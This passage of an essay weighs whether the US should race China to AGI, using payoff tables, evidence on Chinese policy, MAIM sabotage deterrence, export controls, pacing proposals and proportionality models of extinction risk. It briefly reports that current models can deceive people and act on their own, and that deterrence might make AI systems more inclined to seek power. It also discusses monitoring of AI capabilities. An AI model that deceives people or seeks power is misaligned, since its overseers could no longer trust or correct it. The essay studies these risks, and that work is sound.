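Once racing alone scores 3, racing is no longer better whatever the rival does (strictly dominant), because we get 3 either way if the rival holds back. It is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. If nothing we do affects the rival's choice, racing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance that the rival will race.

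The tie also depends on scoring racing alone at exactly 3. Doubts about dominance show that the benefit of racing alone is smaller than supporters think, but a score of 3.5 would fit those doubts equally well and would make racing strictly dominant again.

The defensive aim gives a better reason for the tie. A country that races only to avoid being dominated gains nothing by dominating a rival that was holding back. The original scores give an extra point for supremacy, which a government that claims to want only security cannot count. If it says the point stands for earlier cures and growth, it is appealing to a different aim.

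Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mainly on a different reply, which is that our choice does affect the rival's. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too, while holding back leaves us other ways to restrain it. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect has to be. Let *a* be the probability that the rival races if we race, and *b* the probability that it races if we hold back. With the scores in the third column, racing is worth 3 − 2*a* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*b*, so holding back is better if *b* is less than two thirds of *a*. The same calculation for the other columns gives these thresholds:

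| Scores used | Holding back is better if | Threshold for *b* when *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | *b* < (2*a* − 1)/3 | 0.27 |
| After counting the risks of a race | *b* < *a* − 1/3 | 0.57 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | *b* < 2*a*/3 | 0.60 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | *b* < (2 + 2*a*)/5 | 0.76 |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would race if the United States did. American restraint would be worthwhile only if it lowered that chance to below about 27% on the original scores, or below 60% on the scores in the third column.

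The last revision raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation can reduce both the dangers of AI and the danger of war. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by racing if it expects the other to race, so racing is no longer even weakly dominant. Even if our choice has no effect on the rival's, holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. The higher score depends on the two countries actually cooperating, however. If they both hold back but distrust each other and share nothing, 3 seems closer to the truth.

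Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the thresholds also depend on the size of the gaps between them. An official who thinks domination by China would be far worse than anything else in the table might score it at −10 instead of 0. Her ranking of the outcomes in the final column would stay the same, but her threshold would fall from 0.76 to about 0.25. Someone who fears extinction more than foreign rule might instead score a two-sided race below zero. That person should hold back even if the rival is certain to race, because abstaining alone would still score 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. A government can't use the thresholds to settle what to do, but they show whether two people disagree about the rival's behaviour or about which outcome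 is worst.

### Whether China is racing

The fourth assumption, that someone else is racing, is the easiest to check against evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment and resources showed that China was racing to AGI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

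In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. They would expect a country in a real race to guard its researchers and models much more closely. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, citing less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no clear sign in China's public statements or actions that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. American policy did not consistently fit a race either, since the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

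This evidence concerns what governments do openly. A secret programme would not appear in speeches, although it would still need chips and large data centres. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

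Good Chinese models show that China is competing, but not that its government ranks being the first to reach AGI above its other goals for AI. On the available evidence, the claim that China is already racing is weak, and there is even less evidence about what China would do next. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. If they are right, *a* is high and *b* is much lower, so American restraint is very valuable. Nobody has tested this, because the United States has not yet held back in a way that Beijing could observe.

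### The case for speed

Some writers think that moving quickly could itself make the world safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps proposes in the subtitle of her chapter "Racing toward clarity" that faster AGI development could enhance strategic stability. The chapter appeared in a 2025 volume from RAND and Perry World House. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support the idea that AGI could provide better information and reduce the number of conflicts that begin with a misjudgement.

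Uncertainty about a rival's progress can be dangerous, because a government that cannot tell how close its rival is may prepare for the worst. But a race could increase that uncertainty long before ending it. AI systems are hard to count, and estimates of what they can do are often wrong, so both sides might believe they would win a war. If the purpose of racing is to learn what a rival can do, inspectors could help without either country speeding up. The argument that racing brings clarity is therefore strongest if inspection is impossible.

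Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different case for speed in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. It could then oversee the creation of an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. They say he also assumes the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government, without unacceptable consequences.

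They also doubt that an American government would spend its lead on safety, since the Trump administration had sought dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would obey anyone. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government willing to hurry and then slow down. The easiest way for a government to show it would slow down would be to adopt a binding rule in advance about when to do so.

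### Negotiated limits

Countries could agree not to build AGI until they know how to do it safely, or they could set weaker limits, such as mandatory safety tests and monitoring for dangerous capabilities. At present, a cautious developer tends to fall behind a reckless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an agreement could reverse this by making it worse to violate the rules than to comply with them.

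Such an agreement needs penalties that deter cheating and ways to verify that each country is keeping its word. Training the most capable systems currently takes large clusters of chips, which outsiders can monitor fairly easily. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that verification tools would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other, much as inspections supported nuclear agreements.

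Inspectors might also learn secrets that a country wants to protect, so verification tools have to show whether the country is complying while revealing little else. Enforcement is less developed than verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for it, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Penalties would have to be very strong to deter a country that thought cheating could bring it dominance.

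Rendall and colleagues warn that as algorithms improve, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. An agreement based on monitoring large data centres would then fail. Limits could still be worthwhile if they lasted ten years and scientists used the time well. But an agreement would also make everyone wait longer for some of AI's benefits, and the United States would have to give up part of its lead.

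Some cooperation doesn't require a treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other proposals fail, and suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums. Safety research alone would not stop countries from racing, but it would make an accident less likely if they did, and it would require far less trust than a ban.

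A proposed agreement can count against racing even if it is imperfect. If it stopped most large projects and gave early warning of the rest, it might protect a country better than an uncontrolled race would. Supporters of racing would have to show that the agreement was worse, and pointing out that somebody might cheat is not enough to show that.

### Threatened sabotage

Countries could also deter each other from racing by threatening to wreck any project that went too far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes such a system and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with secret sabotage or open cyberattacks and use physical attacks only as a last resort. If every major power expected this, none would start such a project. The paper argues that these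 threats would cost much less than a race and be less likely to fail.

The proposal could gain time for safety research and diplomacy, but it has serious weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that an advanced AI project might use its own systems to repair its software and watch for intruders. If these defences defeated sabotage and hacking, only missiles would be left. A government that wrongly concluded its rival was training a dangerous system in a particular data centre might then attack the site and start a nuclear war.

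Deterrence also works only if each side believes the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, particularly while many politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat might therefore fail to prevent a race from starting but could still lead to war near the end.

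Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary, because attacks on data centres do not stop researchers elsewhere from improving chips and algorithms. Deterrence might also encourage governments to build AI systems for policing and attacking their rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. But governments would probably train their systems to favour their own side even without deterrence, so it is unclear how much danger this would add.

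Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot determine whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war. They think deterrence most deserves consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close. As a general policy, it compares badly with a verifiable agreement. Deterrence also weakens the case for racing, because a country that races has to expect its rival to consider attacking it.

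### Export controls

Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools slow a rival without requiring the country that imposes them to speed up. Anthropic attributes America's lead in computing power partly to these controls, and says the main task now is not to squander it. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company at a Senate hearing, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic had barred customers in China and companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based there.

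This is a good argument against speeding up. If controls preserve most of the American lead, a faster programme may add little security, while its dangers remain. But a country in a race also tries to slow its competitors, so controls can be part of a race. They are an alternative to racing only if the country uses the time they gain to be more careful.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that American policy has usually combined the two. In its account, the United States would go on offense by helping its companies pursue AGI and on defense by slowing China down. The effort to slow China began with sweeping export controls in October 2022. An observer in Beijing could reasonably see this as an attempt to win and might respond by racing.

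Controls also don't prevent a rival from stealing a model, training on its outputs, or finding algorithms that need fewer chips. Controls are much less dangerous than threats against data centres, and the government imposing them can reduce the danger further by saying what China could do to have them lifted. If nothing China did would get them lifted, it would have little reason to accept limits on its own development.

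### Paced development

Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development altogether. On 28 July 2026, employees of American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that gathered more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not demand an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, analyzes the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, published on Noahpinion.

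The analysis finds that the letter rests on three claims, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The institute (IFP) is uncertain about the danger, so it recommends measures that would do little harm if the danger were exaggerated. In its full report, it proposes that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

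#### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that developers should slow down now. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers would have plenty to study during an extra year or two. If he is right, supporters of racing can no longer say that safety research must wait for more powerful systems.

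His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own rules. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

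Amodei wants to slow down only as far as is possible without China taking the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he combined the plan with limits on chip sales and stronger protection against model theft and copying. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei acknowledges the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

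In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader pacing of the frontier. Freedom Bunker reports that he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compared the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

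As a rough estimate, if American companies are six months ahead and each 90-day wait delays them by its full length, two waits would use up the lead. A twelve-month lead would be gone after about four. The actual loss should be smaller, because some work would continue during the wait and Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy. Even so, a country that plans to repeat these delays for years needs either a much longer lead or an agreement with China.

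Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not be first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that every relevant country joined. This matters because a pause that included China would not let China get ahead, which would leave only Amodei's other two reasons against it. thezvi also says Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice and stop if they can't.

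Others question whether China needs to agree to a slowdown. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the need for coordination assumes that China could otherwise overtake it. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make the worry about China a fairly weak objection. Slowing down alone deserves a trial, because the United States could begin with a short delay and reverse course if China started to catch up, while a race that had already alarmed China would be harder to undo.

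#### Replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he did not want to lose the American lead, but his government has taken some of the easier steps. Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments for the industry, recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. These steps barely slow the United States, so they are little evidence of whether the government would accept a real delay.

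Some members of Congress think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar replied to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but does not think the industry should police itself. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. A government that could slow its own companies by law therefore cannot treat their speed as inevitable when judging whether racing is necessary.

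The Chinese government's criticism of Amodei's call to slow down is practical as well as rhetorical. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes *Global Times* as saying that the plan would shut China out of the global governance of AI. Amodei does want to negotiate with China, and he would not wait for an agreement among democracies first. But under his plan, companies in democracies would set common standards among themselves, and the United States would keep restricting China's access to chips. The Toda Peace Institute objects to relying on a coalition of democracies when the risks are global. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification and that a body with wider legitimacy have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

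A United Nations process could take years, and Amodei expects AI to improve much faster. Talks between Washington and Beijing would involve fewer governments and could start with the incident hotline. But China has little reason to accept inspectors if the agreement would only keep it in second place. American negotiators would probably have to offer something China wants, such as more chips for uses that inspectors could check, or an equal say in the rules.

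## Whether the aim is worth the risk

An effort can be necessary for its aim and still be wrong if the aim is not worth the risk. NATO had a just cause for fighting when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Yet Thomas Hurka observes in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) that most people believe going to war would have been badly wrong, because it could have started a global nuclear war. NATO's leaders, like the builders of frontier AI, faced only a chance of disaster, and that chance was enough to rule out a war for a good cause.

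### The proportionality test

The simplest version of the test multiplies each outcome by its probability. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance of a catastrophe that the effort adds
- *H*, the harm the catastrophe would do
- *q*, the chance the effort adds that its aim will be achieved
- *G*, the good of achieving the aim

The effort is proportionate if *q* × *G* is greater than *p* × *H*. A hopeless effort fails this test because *q* is close to zero, which is why Hurka treats the prospect of success as part of proportionality.

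Both probabilities measure a difference from what would happen otherwise. Hurka compares a war with doing nothing about the wrong that provoked it, but he points out that the world would not stay the same if nothing were done. Letting an aggressor keep its gains encourages other aggressors, so one benefit of resisting is that it avoids encouraging them. An AI developer may likewise compare its programme with a world in which its rivals carry on.

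A company that says the danger is coming anyway has to admit that many of the benefits are too, and count only the benefits it adds. If a rival would find the same cures two years later, the company can count only the benefit of having them two years sooner.

Writers disagree about how much responsibility an attacker bears for harms that depend on someone else's wrongdoing. When guerrillas in Vietnam hid among peasants, the just war theorist Paul Ramsey held the guerrillas responsible for putting the peasants in the line of fire. Hurka leaves open how far such wrongdoing reduces the attacker's responsibility, but he doubts that it can remove all of it. If it could, NATO could have ignored the risk of nuclear war in 1968 because the Soviet Union would have been to blame. By the same reasoning, a developer may argue that attacks by its customers should count less against it, but it can't ignore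 them.

### Which benefits count

Hurka's main argument is that many good effects of a war do nothing to justify it. The Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, and a war may also speed up scientific research or please soldiers who are tired of training. He thinks only the benefits contained in the just cause count, so none of these effects could make an otherwise disproportionate war permissible. Harms have no such limit, so economic damage counts against a war even though economic growth doesn't count in its favor.

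The just cause can include secondary aims. Once Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, disarming Iraq counted in favour of the war, although Hurka thinks it could not have justified starting one. A secondary aim must still involve preventing a wrong or a threat of one. If an aggressor seized oilfields and stopped production, preventing the resulting recession would count, but preventing a recession would not count if a country lawfully stopped exporting its own oil.

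Some invented numbers show what the limit does to the case for AI. Suppose a programme adds a 0.1% chance of human extinction. Just over eight billion people are alive, so the programme causes about 8 million expected deaths among them, leaving aside everyone who might be born later. Suppose it also has three benefits:

- It lowers the chance of a man-made pandemic that would kill 100 million people from 5% to 2%, which saves 3 million expected lives.
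- It has an even chance of bringing forward by five years treatments that would prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, so this saves about 15.5 million expected lives.
- It earns its owners $20 trillion. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values an American life at around $10 million, and at that rate the profit is worth 2 million lives.

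| Benefits counted | Expected lives saved, or their equivalent | Ratio to 8 million expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic averted | 3 million | 0.4 |
| Pandemic averted and cures | 18.5 million | 2.3 |
| Pandemic averted, cures and profit | 20.5 million | 2.6 |

The programme fails if we count only the harm it averts, but passes once we add cures. Profit makes little difference here, but it could decide a closer case. If the treatments arrived only one year early, they would save 3.1 million lives, and the total without profit would be 6.1 million, which is too low. Profit would raise the total to 8.1 million, which is enough, and everyone else would then have to bear the risk because the owners stood to get rich. Prestige has no comparable price, so anyone who wants to count it should say how many strangers' lives it is worth.

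Hurka's limit would exclude profit and prestige from the benefits that count, but it would also exclude cures, because illness is not a wrong that someone commits. Without the cures, the programme's aim would not justify its risk.

### Whether the limit fits a peaceful technology

McMahan once defended a limit like Hurka's but later gave it up. In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (McMahan 2014), he argues that it holds only for harm to people responsible for the wrong, such as an aggressor's soldiers. A soldier's wrongdoing makes him liable to some harm, and benefits unrelated to that wrongdoing can't justify harming him more.

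Bystanders are not liable to any harm, so harming them needs a different justification. McMahan describes two that could apply. Harming bystanders may be the lesser evil if it prevents something far worse for other people, or it may leave the bystanders themselves better off overall, which he calls compensated harm. He discusses a case in which bombing a munitions store reduces the local food supply but also scares off criminals who would have killed everyone in the area. Benefits outside the just cause can count in both kinds of justification.

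Hurka's limit does not fit frontier AI, because almost everyone the technology endangers is a bystander. Cures should therefore count, but McMahan's distinction also shows why it matters who receives them. A new drug can compensate a cancer patient who will get it for a small added danger, and for her the benefit only has to exceed the risk. Exposing someone who will never get the drug to that danger could be justified only as the lesser evil, which requires the benefits to other people to be much larger than the harm.

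Economic benefits count for less. McMahan suggests that if a war made some Americans poorer and others much richer, the gains could outweigh the losses. Similarly, economic growth from AI could help justify the loss of some jobs. But he agrees with Hurka that some benefits carry no weight against some harms. For example, a shareholder's dividend probably does nothing to justify a stranger's death.

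### Saunders's margin

A programme may pass the test because of bad estimates. Saunders therefore rejects a project whose benefits are only 1.1 times its costs. He suggests that ten times might be enough, if the people making the estimate are confident that it isn't wrong by a factor of ten. He also wants them to consider the costs to outsiders, examine benefits as rigorously as risks, and let independent reviewers check for bias.

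With a tenfold margin, an added extinction risk of 0.1% would require benefits worth 80 million lives to justify it. The invented programme's benefits, including its cures and profits, fall far short of that. Saunders also gives a rough upper limit, saying that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first atomic test.

Compared with ordinary mortality, though, the same risk looks much smaller. At 170,000 deaths a day, 8 million people die every 47 days. If AI could end disease and ageing, doing so 47 days sooner would save as many people as the added risk would be expected to kill. Doing so about 15 months sooner would meet even the tenfold margin. Nobody knows whether AI could do this, but the calculation shows why people who expect it to transform medicine will accept risks that horrify others.

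### Growth against extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the two levels of risk he considers, 1% and 2%, to illustrate the trade-off.

The society should keep using AI until

*v* = *g* / *δ*

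where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

If the annual risk is 1%, *g* / *δ* is 10, so the society should continue until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The society would then use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one in three risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster. The society would then stop after four and a half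 years, 57% richer, with a 4% risk of extinction.

If the annual risk is 2%, *g* / *δ* is only 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use AI at all. With gamma at 1, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% therefore reduces the time the society should use AI from 40 years to none, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. The highest acceptable risk is

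*δ*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI)

where *U* is the total well-being of present and future people, with later well-being counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction that the model would accept:

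| What AI brings | Gamma 1.01 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Longer lives justify much more risk, since the gain and the loss are then both years of life. Jones counts every benefit, including the economic ones that Hurka would exclude, yet cures still account for most of the justified risk. These results give little support to a company that defends a serious risk of extinction by promising prosperity alone, unless gamma is close to 1.

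The model also implies that people can reasonably disagree. Extra consumption is worth more to someone in a very poor country, so she might accept a gamble that a rich American would refuse, provided the growth would reach her.

Jones assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. He also says it may be best to delay AI while safety research can still reduce the risk. Houlden extended the model in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, to explore the effect of pausing, and later found an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases that the original missed. Saunders's margin is meant to allow for mistakes like this.

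### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom makes the strongest case for accepting high risks. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. On this view, comparing AI with Russian roulette is misleading because people playing roulette would be healthy if they didn't play.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If it works, medicine keeps everybody's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, so they live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

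(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. A more general version allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the formula would give an average limit of 33%. The limit would also vary widely between people, from 67% for someone with 10 years left to 25% for someone with 60. The model also treats every year as equally valuable. Many people would refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of dying tomorrow and a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. By this calculation they would be making a mistake, but it's hard to call them irrational.

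Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. Higher risks justify waiting, usually for less than ten years. The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because a short wait is enough if it is very fast and a long wait achieves little if it is very slow. He concludes that developers should often move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That plan requires a developer to stop at the right moment, which would be difficult in a close race.

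The harm from waiting depends on how many people would die in the meantime. For people now alive, another year's delay is worthwhile if it increases their chance of surviving the launch by a larger percentage than the percentage of them who would die that year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year, the risk is 18% and the chance of survival has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%.

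About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population each year. At that rate, it would be worth waiting for up to about ten years. But Bostrom's timing model uses a constant death rate, and for people to have an average of 40 years left to live, that rate would have to be 2.5% a year. Waiting would then gain almost nothing. In reality, most people who will die in the next 40 years won't die in the next five, so a constant rate can make a short delay look much more harmful than it would be.

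Not everyone who stands to gain from AI thinks the risk is worth taking. Häggström writes in *Full Speed Ahead* that he is 58 and fears AI could kill him before he reaches 65. He calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for it. Carlsmith doesn't think the direct benefits currently justify building superintelligence either. Launching it would also expose everyone to the risk, and people couldn't opt out the way a patient can refuse surgery.

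### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculations cover only people already alive. He presents this as one perspective among several, and in a reply to readers on LessWrong he says he would not argue that it is the correct one. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

Including future generations can reverse the result. Suppose a year's delay leads to the deaths of 62 million people whom superintelligence would have saved. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose that humanity could survive for another million years with about as many people as today, and that everyone counts equally. A year's delay then loses about a millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers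 the risk by one in a million, a reduction nearly 8,000 times smaller.

In Jones's model, caring about the future doesn't always lead to caution. With gamma at 2 and infinite consumption, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, Jones finds that doubling the length of life would justify a risk of up to 50%.

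Both figures compare using AI now with never using it. If humanity could get the same medicine 20 years later and more safely, future generations would lose very little by waiting, since almost all of them would still live longer. A high limit in Jones's table therefore doesn't show that society should hurry.

Waiting can still put the future at risk if other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would remove that danger. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative. It adds that selfish actors who want to survive would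 accept even greater risks.

#### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

People who count future generations often present the case for delay as simple utilitarianism, since extinction would destroy so much future happiness. Critics reply that AI systems, unlike an asteroid, might kill every human and still build a civilisation that lasts for millions of years. If those systems were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to prefer a human future to theirs. The critics conclude that the case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. They add that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to hurry, because medical advances could save many of those people.

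This argument shows that the utilitarian case for delay needs another premise, such as that AI systems probably would not be conscious or would pursue things of little value. That premise might be true, but nobody has established it. The critics also need to assume that an AI civilisation would be worth nearly as much as a human one. If we expected it to be worth half as much, lowering the risk by two in a million would still justify a year's delay in the million-year example.

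Other reasons for delay have nothing to do with utilitarianism. Killing everyone would wrong each person killed, whatever replaced them. Parents may want their children and grandchildren to live, and people may reasonably care about the survival of languages and traditions they have helped keep alive. A government doesn't need to prove that these concerns are impartial before it acts on them.

### The burden of proof

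If reasonable assumptions can produce limits of 2% and 97%, the calculations cannot settle the matter. We also have to ask who bears the burden of proof when the odds are unknown. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan starts from a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone, so the harm needs a justification. Extending this presumption to grave risks would put the burden of proof on developers.

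*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* puts it there too, by appealing to the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, the principle says that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions. Saunders likewise fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting when a failure would be permanent.

Bostrom denies there is a safe default. He points out that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, most within a few decades. Deaths from disease are irreversible too, so the precautionary principle seems to count against delay as well as speed.

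Developers do not cause the deaths of patients who die during a delay, but they would be responsible for creating a new danger. Most people think it takes a stronger reason to endanger somebody than to leave somebody without help, which is why a doctor may not try a dangerous drug on people who never agreed to take it, even to find a cure for many others. A delay can also end when the evidence improves, while extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Developers should therefore bear the heavier burden of justifying their choice. People who want a delay should also explain how long it should last and how it would reduce the risk, because some patients will die waiting.

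The strength of the evidence matters as well as who provides it. Saunders ranks the evidence that a developer might offer, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risks are impossible. He thinks nobody can provide this for AI, because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically.
2. A theory good enough to estimate the risk precisely, as physicists can sometimes do for nuclear reactions. He thinks this is probably impossible for AI too.
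3. A safety case, meaning an argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to reveal dangerous capabilities and fail.
5. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a fix based on understanding its cause and preventing all similar problems.
6. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a patch for that behaviour alone.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious flaws.
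8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. A general impression that the system is probably safe.

He considers the sixth kind unacceptable for catastrophic risks, because a developer who doesn't understand one problem can't know how many similar problems remain. He would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is acceptable however useful the system is. He doubts that anyone can produce one, so he expects to have to weigh the risks against the benefits, including any reduction in other risks.

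In his November essay, Amodei argues that a model's danger depends on how carefully its developers train and test it, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and adds that the same systems could help defend against AI that others build carelessly.

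He is right that developers can change the risk, and a calculation that takes the risk as given can leave out the most important decision. But proportionality still applies to each way of building AI. Suppose a careful programme would add a 0.01% risk of extinction, or about 800,000 expected deaths, and a faster one would add 0.1%, or 8 million. The benefits of the extra speed would have to justify the additional 7.2 million expected deaths. Those benefits wouldn't include cures that the careful programme would also deliver on time. If the risk depends on a developer's choices, the developer also bears more responsibility when it chooses a dangerous method.

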